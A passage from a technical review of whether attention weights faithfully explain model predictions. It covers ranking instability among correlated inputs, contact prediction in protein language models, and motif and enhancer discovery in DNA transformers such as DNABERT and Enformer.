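The penalty reduced conicity to about the level of random vectors and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On SST and IMDb, however, the diverse LSTM did little or no better than the network without context, so diversity training may have removed most of the benefit of context on those datasets. On Amazon reviews, the diverse LSTM still led the network without context by five points.

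Diversity training makes the predictions depend more on the weights, and it also makes the weights look more sensible. Ordinary LSTMs placed 28.6 per cent of their attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11 per cent of the tokens. People preferred the diverse model's weights in 72.3 per cent of the Yelp samples, which is evidence that the weights are plausible, not that they are faithful.

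Diversity training makes the input vectors less alike, but the weights on correlated inputs could still vary between runs. In the DNA example, the vectors for the A and the T could be perpendicular, and so have low conicity, yet carry the same information. Two runs could then split the weight between them differently. Training with the penalty also produces a different model, so it can't be used to explain a model that is already in use.

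### The argument that no ranking can be stable

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of collinear inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the importance scores some method assigns for a given model, a stable ranking is the same for every training run, and a complete ranking has no ties. This definition of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because the scores themselves may misrepresent what the model's output depends on.

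Suppose one training run gives input j a higher score than input k, and another run does the opposite. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both runs. That order contradicts the scores from one of the runs, so a complete and stable ranking cannot be faithful to both.

The argument depends on runs disagreeing, and it is harder to establish when correlation causes them to disagree. Caraker and colleagues show that it does when inputs are interchangeable. If swapping two inputs leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the training procedure doesn't inherently favor either one, each should rank higher than the other in half the runs.

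Correlation makes the order of two inputs' importance unstable only when the inputs are also similarly important. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed stable because age contributed about three times as much. In breast-cancer data, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. These experiments used decision trees and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among inputs by averaging each one's contribution over combinations of the others.

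Caraker and colleagues also tested attention in DistilBERT, scoring each token by the average weight it received over all layers and heads. For the first test, they made ten variants of the model without retraining it, by adding random noise to the learned parameters of its attention layers. In ten sentences, 88 per cent of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens had a flip rate above 10 per cent. Caraker and colleagues say that these variants represent the full set of similarly good models, but that would require the variants to perform as well as the original.

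| How the models differed | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% | Mean rank correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, ten models | 88% | 0.637 |
| Fine-tuning with five seeds, one pass through the data | 14.5% | 0.956 |
| Fine-tuning with five seeds, three passes | 14.5% | 0.965 |

Actual training changed the ranking far less than the noise did. Caraker and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.001 per parameter, a twentieth of the size of the noise. All five fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained model, so the test provides little evidence about models trained separately from scratch. With only five models, one run that differs from the others is enough for a pair to count as unstable.

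Caraker and colleagues attribute the instability to neighbouring words that carry related information, such as "not" and "bad". Their tests don't compare correlated pairs with uncorrelated ones, so they can't establish that cause. They call this evidence preliminary and state that their theorem does not formally cover transformer attention. The contradiction in the proof would apply to any scores on which two runs disagree, including attention weights, but they have not proved that correlated tokens cause such disagreement between training runs of a transformer.

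### Competition and close weights

Correlated inputs can also reduce each other's weights within a single model. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, examined this in TabPFN, which uses labelled examples in its input to predict labels for a new table without retraining. They built artificial tables with 512 columns, two of which determined the label. Another 1 to 128 columns were nonlinear transformations of those two, and the rest were random.

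The model's AUROC stayed high throughout, but attention shifted from the two original columns to the transformed ones, and the originals sometimes dropped out of the top two. In a separate test, adding hundreds of random columns never pushed them out of the top two. With eight transformed columns, SHAP also ranked one of the originals outside the top two. This agreement between SHAP and the attention weights suggests that the predictions depended partly on the transformed columns, although some of the lost attention could be the dilution described in the previous section. Hu and Ghelichi used one pretrained model, so they measured the effect of changing the table and not the variation between training runs.

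The order of two nearly equal weights carries little information. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) compared attention with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They grouped hidden states by the rank of their weight within each text and estimated how informative each group was about the model's output. They then used a weighted Kendall's tau to measure whether higher-ranked states were also more informative.

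The average tau was 0.80 for additive attention, which scores each state with a small neural network, and 0.45 for dot-product attention, the type that transformers use. Models with a low tau tended to have more even weights. Replacing the softmax with a version that exaggerates differences raised tau or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 model settings. For redundant inputs, however, sharpening the weights could make an arbitrary preference look decisive. Wen and colleagues studied classifiers with a single attention layer and note that their analysis links the output to hidden states, not the original words.

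### A different explanation or a different model?

Models from two training runs with different attention weights may depend on different inputs. In the DNA example, suppose one model gives positions 10 and 40 weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both make the same predictions on every training sequence, but their predictions may differ if the A at position 10 is changed and the T at position 40 is kept.

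| Sequence | Output of run 1 | Output of run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A at 10, T at 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Another letter at 10, T at 40 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| A at 10, another letter at 40 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The two models now give opposite answers. Their attention weights differed because the models themselves differed, and giving the same explanation for both would have hidden that difference.

With the planted articles, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues' models all relied on the same kind of word, but the attention on those words varied widely between models. Every model needed the useful articles to reach 97 per cent accuracy.

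Wen and colleagues found that a heat map over words can change greatly between models while each model's weights still track its own informative hidden states. They trained adversaries like those of Wiegreffe and Pinter. On news articles, the average divergence from the original attention reached 0.664, close to the maximum of 0.69, yet tau fell by at most 0.09 across seven datasets. These results fit the idea that the adversaries had moved information to other positions.

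Researchers can tell the cases apart by changing each correlated input separately, and then both together, in every trained model. If the models respond alike, only the explanation is unstable, but if they respond differently, they depend on different inputs. Changing one input without the other breaks a correlation that held throughout training, so this test can't avoid the unusual inputs that Hase and colleagues warn about.

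### Averages, groups and ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance scores over at least 25 training runs. In a credit dataset, this reduced the flip rate of one unstable pair from 40 per cent to 0. In another, two monthly bill amounts with a correlation of about 0.95 still had a flip rate of 16 per cent after averaging. The number of runs needed is about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average gap between two inputs' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap between runs. This gives 11 runs if the gap is half the standard deviation and 271 if it is a tenth. Training a large language model even 11 times would be prohibitively expensive.

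An average also doesn't show what any particular model uses. The two DNA models' weights average to 0.5 on each position, but so would the weights of two models that each use both positions equally. In a simulated lending system, the main reason for rejection varied among 25 models for 43.2 per cent of rejected applicants. Averaging gave every applicant a stable reason, but an applicant rejected by one deployed model may want to know what that model used.

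Attention is also difficult to average across training runs because heads with the same number may have different functions in different runs. Researchers have to combine the heads into one score per token first, as Caraker and colleagues did, which loses any pattern specific to one head.

Madhyastha and Jain instead average the model's parameters during training. After each pass through the data, training continues from the running average. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds by 72 per cent on average, although the accuracy of their convolutional model on Diabetes fell from 87.4 to 85.9 per cent. The method produces a single model, and its attention weights are the ones that model uses in its computation. But the 72 per cent figure doesn't measure variation in attention, and weights that agree across runs could still be arbitrary. For example, if every run gave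 position 10 the most weight, the data still wouldn't provide a reason to choose it over position 40.

Summing the weights over a group of correlated inputs needs only one model. Both DNA models then give the pair a total weight of 1, which is correct for every sequence in the training data, but the sum hides the fact that the models give opposite answers when the correlation breaks. The result also depends on how strongly two inputs must be correlated to be grouped, and large groups tend to receive large totals. Zhou and colleagues' figures show that grouping can fail altogether, since the shares they reported were already sums over all the useful articles in a review.

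Reporting a tie leaves the order of the tied inputs out of the ranking. Caraker and colleagues suggest testing the difference between two inputs over about five runs by dividing the mean difference by its standard error, and treating the order as unresolved if the absolute value of the result is below 1.96. Suppose input 1's weight minus input 2's is 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in five runs. The mean is 0.06 and the standard error is about 0.09, so the ratio is about 0.65 and the inputs tie. Such a tie can mean that the inputs are interchangeable, that different runs use different ones, or that five runs are too few to tell, so publishing the individual differences as well is more informative.

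## Protein models: attention, contacts and correlated positions

Proteins are a useful test of how attention handles correlated inputs because researchers can measure both the correlations and the physical structure behind many of them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Two amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein. Researchers call such a pair a contact, usually when the two are less than 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) apart. Protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids in millions of sequences, and many contacts appear in their attention maps.

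### Why positions vary together

Biologists collect related proteins from many species and line them up so that corresponding positions share a column. In such an alignment, two columns can be correlated for several reasons:

- The positions are in contact. If a large amino acid at one position fits against a small one at another, a mutation that enlarges the second may be harmless only if the first becomes smaller.
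- The proteins share ancestors. Suppose half the sequences descend from a protein with leucine at position 5 and lysine at position 90, and the other half from one with valine and arginine there. If few of them have changed since, the two columns are almost perfectly correlated, even if neither position ever affected the other.
- The influence is indirect. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C can be correlated without touching.

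### Where a near-singular matrix must be inverted

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, B and C also have a correlation of 0.8, and A is related to C only through B. The correlation between A and C is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, high enough to look like a contact. Inverting the covariance matrix removes it:

| Pair | Correlation | Entry in the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | −2.22 |
| B and C | 0.80 | −2.22 |
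| A and C | 0.64 | 0 |

An entry in the inverse describes how two positions are related when all the others are held fixed. The best linear prediction of A from B and C agrees with this. It is 0.8 times B plus 0 times C, because C does not improve the prediction once B is known.

Direct-coupling analysis applies this idea to alignments. It fits a Potts model, which gives each pair of positions a 20-by-20 table with one coupling for each combination of amino acids. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, trace the method to a 1999 proposal that other groups revived in 2008 and 2009. Some versions estimate the couplings by inverting a covariance matrix, and in those versions collinearity does cause the problem that Wang and colleagues attribute to attention.

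To compute the covariance matrix, researchers give each position 20 columns of zeros and ones, one per amino acid, so a protein with 200 positions has 4,000 columns. A covariance matrix estimated from N sequences has a rank of at most N − 1. With 1,000 sequences, at least 3,001 of the 4,000 eigenvalues are therefore 0, and the matrix has no inverse. Adding sequences can reduce the number of zero eigenvalues, but if the alignment has no gaps, at least 200 will remain because the 20 columns for each position always sum to 1.

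Inverting a matrix can amplify errors even when the inverse exists. Suppose a sampling error raises the correlation between A and C by 0.01. This changes their entry in the inverse from 0 to −0.08 if neighbouring correlations are 0.8, and from 0 to −1.06 if they are 0.95. The direct couplings are also larger in the second case, but the error relative to them is still more than three times as large as in the first.

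The usual remedy is regularisation. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, use the formula

couplings = −(covariance + (4.5/√N) × I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This adds 4.5/√N to every eigenvalue. With 1,000 sequences the addition is 0.14, so no eigenvalue is 0 and the inverse exists. The price is some bias. In the A–B–C chain, adding 0.14 changes the entry for A and C from 0 to −0.24, compared with −1.06 for the neighbouring pairs, so a little of the indirect correlation returns.

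Rao and colleagues encountered the numerical problem with PSICOV, a program that estimates a sparse inverse covariance matrix. With its default settings, it failed to converge on 24 of their 14,842 test proteins. Stronger regularisation fixed all but six of these cases.

Gremlin, another direct-coupling program, avoids the inversion by searching for the couplings that best predict each position from all the others. This is closer to regression and has the same difficulty with collinear inputs, so Gremlin also needs regularisation, which it adjusts to the number of sequences.

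### Heads that align with contacts and binding sites

A protein transformer usually processes a single sequence without an alignment, and it does not invert a covariance matrix. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) examined whether its attention weights still match known biology. They ran five models on 5,000 sequences and kept only weights above 0.3. For each head, they counted how many of these weights linked amino acids that were in contact and at least six positions apart in the chain. They did the same for binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules.

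| Model | Contacts, best head | Binding sites, best head |
|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 44.7% | 48.2% |
| ProtAlbert | 55.7% | over 50% |
| ProtBert | 58.5% | 50.7% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 63.2% | 45.6% |
| ProtXLNet | 44.5% | 15.1% |
| Background frequency | 1.3% | 4.8% |

The differences from the background were statistically significant after correction for testing every head. Vig and colleagues also wanted to compare the heads with those of untrained models and models trained on scrambled sequences, but neither kind produced any attention weight above 0.3, so they shuffled the trained models' attention weights instead.

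These baselines rule out chance, but not simpler explanations of what a head does. In TapeBert, the sixth head of layer 11 put 49 per cent of its attention on binding sites. It also put 64 per cent on positions that cells modify chemically after making the protein, which are only 0.8 per cent of all positions. But in a separate analysis, the same head put 83 per cent of its attention on cysteine, which makes up 1.3 per cent of amino acids. Cysteines often bind metals or form chemical bonds with each other, so a head that only finds cysteines could appear to find functional sites. A better baseline would compare the head's attention to cysteines inside binding sites with its attention to cysteines elsewhere.

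Vig and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict contacts from each layer of TapeBert. The token vectors gained contact information gradually over many layers, whereas the attention weights contained it mainly in the last one or two. A layer's token vectors can therefore hold information about contacts that its attention heat maps don't show. They call their analyses "purely associative" and don't claim that attention explains the models' predictions.

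### Predicting contacts from the maps

Rao and colleagues predicted contacts from the attention maps of ESM-1b, a protein model with 33 layers of 20 heads. For each of the 660 heads, they added the attention map to its transpose, so that the score for positions i and j was the same in both directions, and corrected the result for background. They then fitted a logistic regression on only 20 proteins of known structure to predict whether two positions are in contact from their scores in all the maps. The regression's penalty left 102 heads with non-zero coefficients.

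The table shows the results for pairs of positions at least 24 apart. Each method lists as many pairs as the protein has amino acids, and each number in the table is the share of those pairs that are real contacts.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, using ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, using larger alignments | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, average of the ten best heads | 38.5% |
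| ESM-1b, regression on 1 protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression on 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| ESM-1b, regression on Gremlin's predictions for 20 proteins | 39.9% |

A regression can't learn how proteins fold from 20 examples, let alone one, so the contact information must already have been in the attention maps. The last row supports this, because that regression was fitted without any structures. Fitting to a single protein is risky, though, because accuracy varies more. The standard deviation was 8.9 percentage points over 100 regressions fitted to one protein each, compared with 0.3 points for regressions fitted to 20.

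ESM-1b had only a modest advantage over Gremlin with larger alignments, doing better on 55 per cent of the proteins. It was more accurate for proteins with fewer than 1,000 aligned sequences, where direct-coupling analysis has the least data. ESM-1b uses the same parameters for all protein families, so it can apply what it learned from one family to another.

Some of the predicted contacts counted as errors may be real. In one protein, the model predicted contacts between positions that are far apart in the folded chain. This protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the predicted contacts were between the two chains.

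### The average product correction

The background correction that Rao and colleagues used comes from earlier work on alignments, where some positions score highly with almost every other position because their columns vary a lot or reflect shared ancestry. If F(i, j) is the score of a pair, the average product correction is

corrected F(i, j) = F(i, j) − (sum of row i × sum of column j) / sum of all scores

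The subtracted term is the score we would expect if each score depended only on the general levels of its two positions. For example, take four positions. Position 1 scores 16 with itself and 4 with every other position. Positions 3 and 4 are in contact and score 3 with each other. All other scores are 1.

| Pair | Raw score | Expected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 3.70 | 0.30 |
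| 1 and 3, or 1 and 4 | 4 | 4.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 1 | 1.19 | −0.19 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 1.53 | 1.47 |

The raw scores rank the true contact below every pair that includes position 1, and the corrected scores rank it first. An attention map has the same problem when one token, such as an attention sink, receives weight from all positions. After the map is added to its transpose, each token's row sum is 1, the total weight it assigns, plus the total weight it receives. The correction therefore subtracts the most from the scores of tokens that receive the most weight.

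The correction doesn't remove indirect correlation. Applied to the correlations in the A–B–C chain, with zeros on the diagonal, it gives A and B a score of 0.29 and A and C a score of 0.18, so the false pair (A and C) still scores more than half as high as a true one.

Attention maps don't always need the correction either. In *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2021) found that the correction raised the accuracy of Potts models by a median of 10 percentage points but made almost no difference to ProtBert-BFD. They averaged only six of ProtBert-BFD's heads, chosen because each predicted contacts well by itself. These heads may have had little background to remove.

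### Attention compared with direct coupling

Bhattacharya and colleagues built a layer that is halfway between a Potts model and ordinary attention, which they call factored attention. In a Potts model, the coupling between amino acid a at position i and amino acid b at position j is a separate number for every combination. Factored attention instead computes it as a sum over heads:

coupling(i, a; j, b) = Σₕ wₕ(i, j) × vₕ(a, b)

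Here wₕ(i, j) is a softmax attention weight, averaged over the two directions. It depends only on the positions, so it is the same for every sequence in a protein family. The table vₕ(a, b) serves as the values. It contains preferences between amino acids and is the same for all positions.

On 748 protein families, the median share of correct contacts was 46 per cent for factored attention, 47 per cent for Potts models and 48 per cent for ProtBert-BFD. Factored attention needed about 3.2 billion parameters across all the families, compared with 12 billion for the Potts models. A single layer of ordinary attention, whose weights can change with the sequence, did worse at every alignment size.

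The amino acid preferences were largely interchangeable between families. When Bhattacharya and colleagues learned them from one family and reused them for the other 747, accuracy fell by more than 5 points for only six of those families. In this layer, the attention weights therefore hold most of the information that distinguishes one family's contacts from another's. The weights are the only connection between positions, so the model depends on them by design. But Bhattacharya and colleagues read the contacts from the complete couplings, which combine weights and preferences, much as Kobayashi and colleagues measured weighted value vectors instead of weights.

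Training can favour direct couplings without inverting a matrix. As in the regression above, C does not improve a model's prediction of A when the model is also given B. If B is hidden too, the best prediction of A is 0.64 times C, so the indirect relation becomes useful. Protein language models are trained with several amino acids hidden at once, so learning some indirect relations can also improve their predictions. This may be part of why both Potts models and factored attention found contacts slightly better when trained to predict one position at a time.

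### Reading couplings from the output

Zhang and colleagues avoid attention maps and measure how the output responds to mutations. They studied ESM-2, a later model in the same series as ESM-1b, in its version with 3 billion parameters. Their method, the categorical Jacobian, works as follows:

1. Replace the amino acid at one position with each of the alternatives in turn.
2. After each replacement, record the change in the model's scores for all 20 amino acids at every position.
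3. Repeat this for every position, which gives a 20-by-20 table for each pair, like the couplings of a Potts model.
4. Reduce each table to one number, the square root of its sum of squares, and apply the average product correction.

For a protein of 200 amino acids, this procedure takes 3,800 runs on mutated sequences. Applied to a Potts model, it returns exactly that model's couplings. It can separate direct from indirect relations because it changes only one position at a time. If a model predicts position A from position B alone, changing position C does not affect the prediction for A.

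Small changes to the input, as in a gradient, predicted contacts less accurately than complete replacements. On 1,431 proteins, 80 per cent of the categorical Jacobian's top predictions were correct, compared with 67 per cent for the regularised inverse covariance and 87 per cent for a regression on ESM-2's attention maps. These figures are not comparable with those of Rao and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues took half as many pairs per protein, counted pairs up to 10 ångströms apart as contacts and chose proteins with more than 1,000 aligned sequences.

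Unlike an attention map, the Jacobian is evidence about what the output depends on, but it can understate the importance of positions that duplicate each other, as leave-one-out importance can. *Protein Language Models Capture Structural and Functional Epistasis in a Zero-Shot Setting* compares protein models' scores with laboratory measurements. It reports that the scores reproduce epistasis, the dependence of one mutation's effect on the rest of the sequence, without any training on such measurements.

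Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs to predict contacts. They masked everything except two segments of 11 amino acids that the model had predicted to be in contact, then unmasked more of the sequence. For segments whose centres were 15 positions apart, unmasking about 16 amino acids on the outer side of each segment restored half of the predicted contacts. Unmasking amino acids at random was only about a third as effective. In one starch-binding protein, the predicted contact between two segments was absent with 13 extra amino acids on each side and fully restored with 14.

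They conclude that ESM-2 stores pairs of short sequence patterns that tend to touch, and has not learned the physics of folding. Predictions for shortened proteins, which cells sometimes produce, support this conclusion. For 18 of these proteins, structure predictors generally returned the shape that the matching fragment has in the full protein. For a shortened form of myoglobin that lacks two helices, the prediction kept the rest in place and exposed a water-repelling cleft that the helices normally fill. No experiment has determined the real shapes of these shortened proteins, but the predictions are physically implausible.

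### Repeated sequences

A protein model can use an exact copy of a segment to predict a masked amino acid. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, masked one amino acid in a short protein segment and had a smaller version of ESM-2 predict it. The model gave the highest probabilities to three large water-repelling amino acids, including the correct one, tryptophan. When they appended a second copy of the segment, the model predicted tryptophan with certainty.

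Masking the matching position in the second copy made the model uncertain again, while masking a different position did not. Replacing the tryptophan at the matching position with lysine, which doesn't suit that position, made the model confidently predict lysine. The same pattern held across thousands of protein segments. Kantroo and colleagues therefore established, without looking at an attention map, that the model's output depended on the matching position.

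They also replaced the matching amino acid with two different ones, giving the model two candidates to copy. The model favoured the right-hand candidate when the mask was near the start of the sequence, and the left-hand one when it was near the end. There is no biological reason for this preference. They suspect that the model chooses the candidate in the longer unbroken repeat.

### Attention to three-dimensional distance

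In the studies above, the models never received a protein's structure. Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance*, added the coordinates of each amino acid to its token vector. They show mathematically that an ordinary attention head can then make its weights fall with distance along a bell curve:

weight before normalisation = exp(−c × distance²)

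The constant c sets the head's range. If the weight halves at 8 ångströms, it falls to a sixteenth at 16.

Ellmen and colleagues trained two small transformers on about 36,000 protein chains, one with coordinates and one without. The model with coordinates recovered 38 per cent of masked amino acids, and the other recovered 23 per cent. To isolate the effect of distance on attention, they then gave every token the same amino acid and the same place in the sequence, and varied only the coordinates. In the early layers of the model with coordinates, average attention closely followed the bell curve.

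The model without coordinates showed no relation between attention and distance, but it could not have shown one in this test. The amino acids and sequence positions were all equal, so the model's tokens were identical and it had to give them equal weights. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the contacts that Vig and Rao found in models trained on sequences alone, because those models infer contacts from patterns of amino acids, which the test removed.

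Because the experiment changed the distances directly, it shows what determines the attention weights, but not how much the predictions depend on them. The model recovered masked amino acids better with coordinates, but the coordinates could also help through the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

### Information in the map and reliance on it

If an attention map predicts contacts, the model contains information about them. The model's predictions could still depend very little on that information, for example if the heads that link contacts have short value vectors. A large regression coefficient doesn't prove that a head matters either, and the same was true of the coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted.

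*Protein contacts are already in the attention* reports that a simple average of a few attention heads, chosen with as few as 10 proteins of known structure, finds contacts at least as well as the categorical Jacobian in every model tested except the smallest. For the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, the average was 9 percentage points more accurate than the Jacobian on a small test set of 29 proteins. The average is also more practical for finding contacts because it needs only one run of the model, while the Jacobian needs thousands.

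But this comparison uses real structures as its standard, so it measures which method identifies protein contacts more accurately. If attention maps contain contacts that the Jacobian misses, the Jacobian may be a noisy measure of what the model's output depends on, or the output may not depend on those contacts. Accuracy on known structures can't tell us which is true.

A direct test would be to mask an amino acid, block attention between its position and a contact, and measure how much the prediction worsens. The control would block an equally large attention weight on a non-contact position equally far away in the chain. Researchers could also ablate the heads that best predict contacts and compare the effect with that of ablating other heads in the same layers.

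Pairs of positions that receive a large attention weight but are not in contact would be especially informative. If changing one position in such a pair alters the model's prediction at the other, the attention map may correctly show that the model uses one to predict the other, even though it is wrong about which positions are in contact in the protein.

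## DNA models: overlapping tokens, linked variants and regulatory sites

Researchers use the attention maps of DNA models to look for sites that control genes. Many of these sites contain motifs, short patterns of DNA bases (A, C, G and T) that particular proteins bind. Motifs occur in promoters, the regions where cells start to copy a gene, and in enhancers, which can raise a gene's activity from tens of thousands of bases away. As with protein contacts, an attention map can highlight a real motif even if the model's prediction depends on something else.

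### Where the correlations come from

Tokens in a DNA model can be correlated because they overlap, because a sequence repeats itself, or because people inherit nearby variants together.

DNABERT, an early transformer for DNA (Ji and colleagues, 2021), uses overlapping tokens. In its six-letter version, a window moves along the sequence one letter at a time, so ACGTTGCA becomes ACGTTG, CGTTGC and GTTGCA. Neighbouring tokens share five letters, so only four of the 4,096 possible tokens can follow any given one. A masked token's two neighbours together contain all its letters, and hiding a single letter from the model requires masking all six tokens that contain it. The review *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) lists this leakage between adjacent tokens as a weakness of the scheme.

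Overlap spreads the evidence about each letter over as many as six tokens. It doesn't make the token vectors collinear, a condition that Wang and colleagues assume in their proof, because DNABERT learns a separate vector for each of the 4,096 tokens.

DNABERT-2 dropped the overlapping tokens. Its vocabulary starts from single letters and grows by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair, so the tokens vary in length. According to *DNA Language Models* (2026), the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and makes sequences about five times shorter.

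Repeated motifs affect every model that reads DNA sequences. If a promoter contains two copies of a motif, an attention head may divide its weight between them, as in the earlier examples with near-copies. But the two copies can produce different tokens. The Nucleotide Transformer cuts DNA into non-overlapping six-letter tokens, so a copy that starts one letter later relative to the cuts is split into different tokens.

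The third source is linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of certain variants to occur together across a population. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so people usually inherit nearby variants together. Suppose half of all chromosomes carry variant A, half carry variant B, and 45 per cent carry both. If the variants were independent, only 25 per cent would carry both. Their correlation is

r = (0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8

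DNABERT's initial training used a single human reference genome, which contains no information about which variants tend to occur together, while the Nucleotide Transformer's training data included 3,202 human genomes and so captured these correlations. Correlation between variants, called linkage disequilibrium, matters most for models whose tokens are the variants themselves.

### Motifs from DNABERT's attention

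Ji and colleagues turned DNABERT's attention weights into motifs. Consens, Papernot and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Genomic Interpretability*, reused their code and outline the procedure:

1. Find continuous stretches of DNA with high attention scores.
2. Use a statistical test to keep the patterns that occur more often than expected.
3. Align and merge similar patterns into a table of how often each letter occurs at each position.
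4. Compare the table with known motifs in a database called JASPAR.

Step 2 makes the results more biologically plausible, but it tests the sequences rather than the model. A pattern can be common in promoters even if DNABERT doesn't use it. *Interpretable Prediction of DNA Replication Origins in S. Cerevisiae* (2025) applies a similar method to yeast, combining DNABERT's attention maps with a standard motif-finding program.

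Consens and colleagues tested whether attention weights identify the bases that the model depends on. They fine-tuned DNABERT to recognise promoters and enhancers in sequences of up to 200 bases, then replaced the 20 highest-scoring bases with other letters chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on 500 sequences from the class that the model learned best in each task.

| Task | Unchanged | 20 bases chosen by relevance propagation | 20 bases chosen by attention | Entirely random sequence |
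|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 96.8% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 30.6% |
| Enhancers | 87.6% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 38.6% |

On the promoter task, mutating the bases with the most attention did no more damage than mutating random bases. On enhancers, attention scored 2.2 points below relevance propagation, a difference of only 11 sequences. The comparison also slightly favours relevance propagation, because Consens and colleagues report the better of its two versions.

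Overlapping tokens give random mutations an advantage in this test. Changing 20 adjacent bases alters only 25 tokens, but changing 20 random bases in a 200-base sequence alters about 92 of its 195 tokens. If a method correctly finds one continuous motif, mutating that motif therefore changes far fewer tokens than mutating random bases. This may partly explain attention's poor result, although relevance propagation had the same disadvantage and still did better than random on promoters.

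The motifs also depended on the method. In the promoter task, attention and the two versions of relevance propagation were applied to the same model, but each gave a top match from a different family of DNA-binding proteins.

### From gene starts to enhancers

Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues examined attention over much longer distances in *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (2021). Their model, Enformer, predicts gene activity in many tissues and cell types from about 196,000 bases of DNA. Convolutional layers first condense the sequence so each token stands for 128 bases. An attention weight can therefore point to an enhancer but not to a motif inside it.

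Avsec and colleagues calculated attention from the starts of several genes to the surrounding DNA. CRISPR interference experiments, in which researchers silence a stretch of DNA in living cells and check whether a gene's activity falls, had already identified enhancers for these genes. The team compared the attention weights with gradients multiplied by the input. The scores highlighted promoters and enhancers more than 20,000 bases away, and they correlated with a chemical mark found on active regulatory DNA. An older model, Basenji2, can't use sequence more than 20,000 bases away, so it missed several of the enhancers.

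Enformer computes one set of attention weights for all its outputs, so its attention map is the same for a blood cell and a liver cell, even if an enhancer is active in only one of them. Gradients can differ between cell types because they are calculated for a particular output. Simulated mutation can also give different results for different cell types. It replaces each base with each of the three alternatives and records how much the chosen output changes. This requires a lot of computation, with about 590,000 runs needed to cover Enformer's whole input.

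The agreement with CRISPR experiments is good evidence that Enformer's weights can point to real enhancers, but it doesn't measure how much the predictions depend on those enhancers. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (2023) found Enformer the best of the models it tested for studying promoters, but concluded that current models mostly ignore distant enhancers. A head may therefore give visible weight to an enhancer that barely affects the predicted gene activity.

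Some researchers still make stronger claims for attention. *Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) calls its model's attention maps "directly interpretable as regulatory structure". The first version's predictions had a correlation of 0.503 with the measured effects of silencing enhancers, but this correlation does not test the attention maps.

### Relevance propagation in DNABERT-2

In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) asked whether explanations of a DNA transformer can be as good as those of convolutional networks, an older design that scans DNA for short patterns. They adapted AttnLRP, the relevance method described earlier, to DNABERT-2 and applied ordinary relevance propagation to the convolutional networks.

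Their first dataset contained 36,131 human sequences of 251 bases each. Each sequence was either a promoter without a common motif called the TATA box or random coding DNA. The second dataset contained 6,914 fruit-fly sequences with a median length of 2,142 bases, and half of them were enhancers. Consens and colleagues appear to have used the same promoter dataset, although they describe its two classes as promoters with and without a TATA box.

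| | Promoters: DNABERT-2 | Promoters: convolutional | Enhancers: DNABERT-2 | Enhancers: convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 84.6% | 78% | 77% |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 5.22 | 5.06 | 6.63 | 7.17 |
| Equivalent number of equally relevant bases | 185 | 158 | 757 | 1,300 |

The Gini index is higher when a few bases hold most of the relevance, and entropy is higher when relevance is more evenly spread. The last row gives the number of equally relevant bases that would produce each entropy. For a 251-base promoter, the DNABERT-2 explanation has the same entropy as one that spreads relevance evenly over 185 bases. Kurth and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model have similarly sparse explanations, but neither kind's explanations are concentrated enough to isolate a short motif without further processing.

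These figures also leave out the relevance assigned to the classification token at the start and the separator at the end. In DNABERT-2, these two tokens received a large share, and the share left for DNA shrank as sequences grew longer. Kurth and colleagues removed both tokens and rescaled the remaining relevance. This makes patterns in the DNA visible but hides how little relevance the DNA had received. Deleting the sink column from an attention map causes the same problem.

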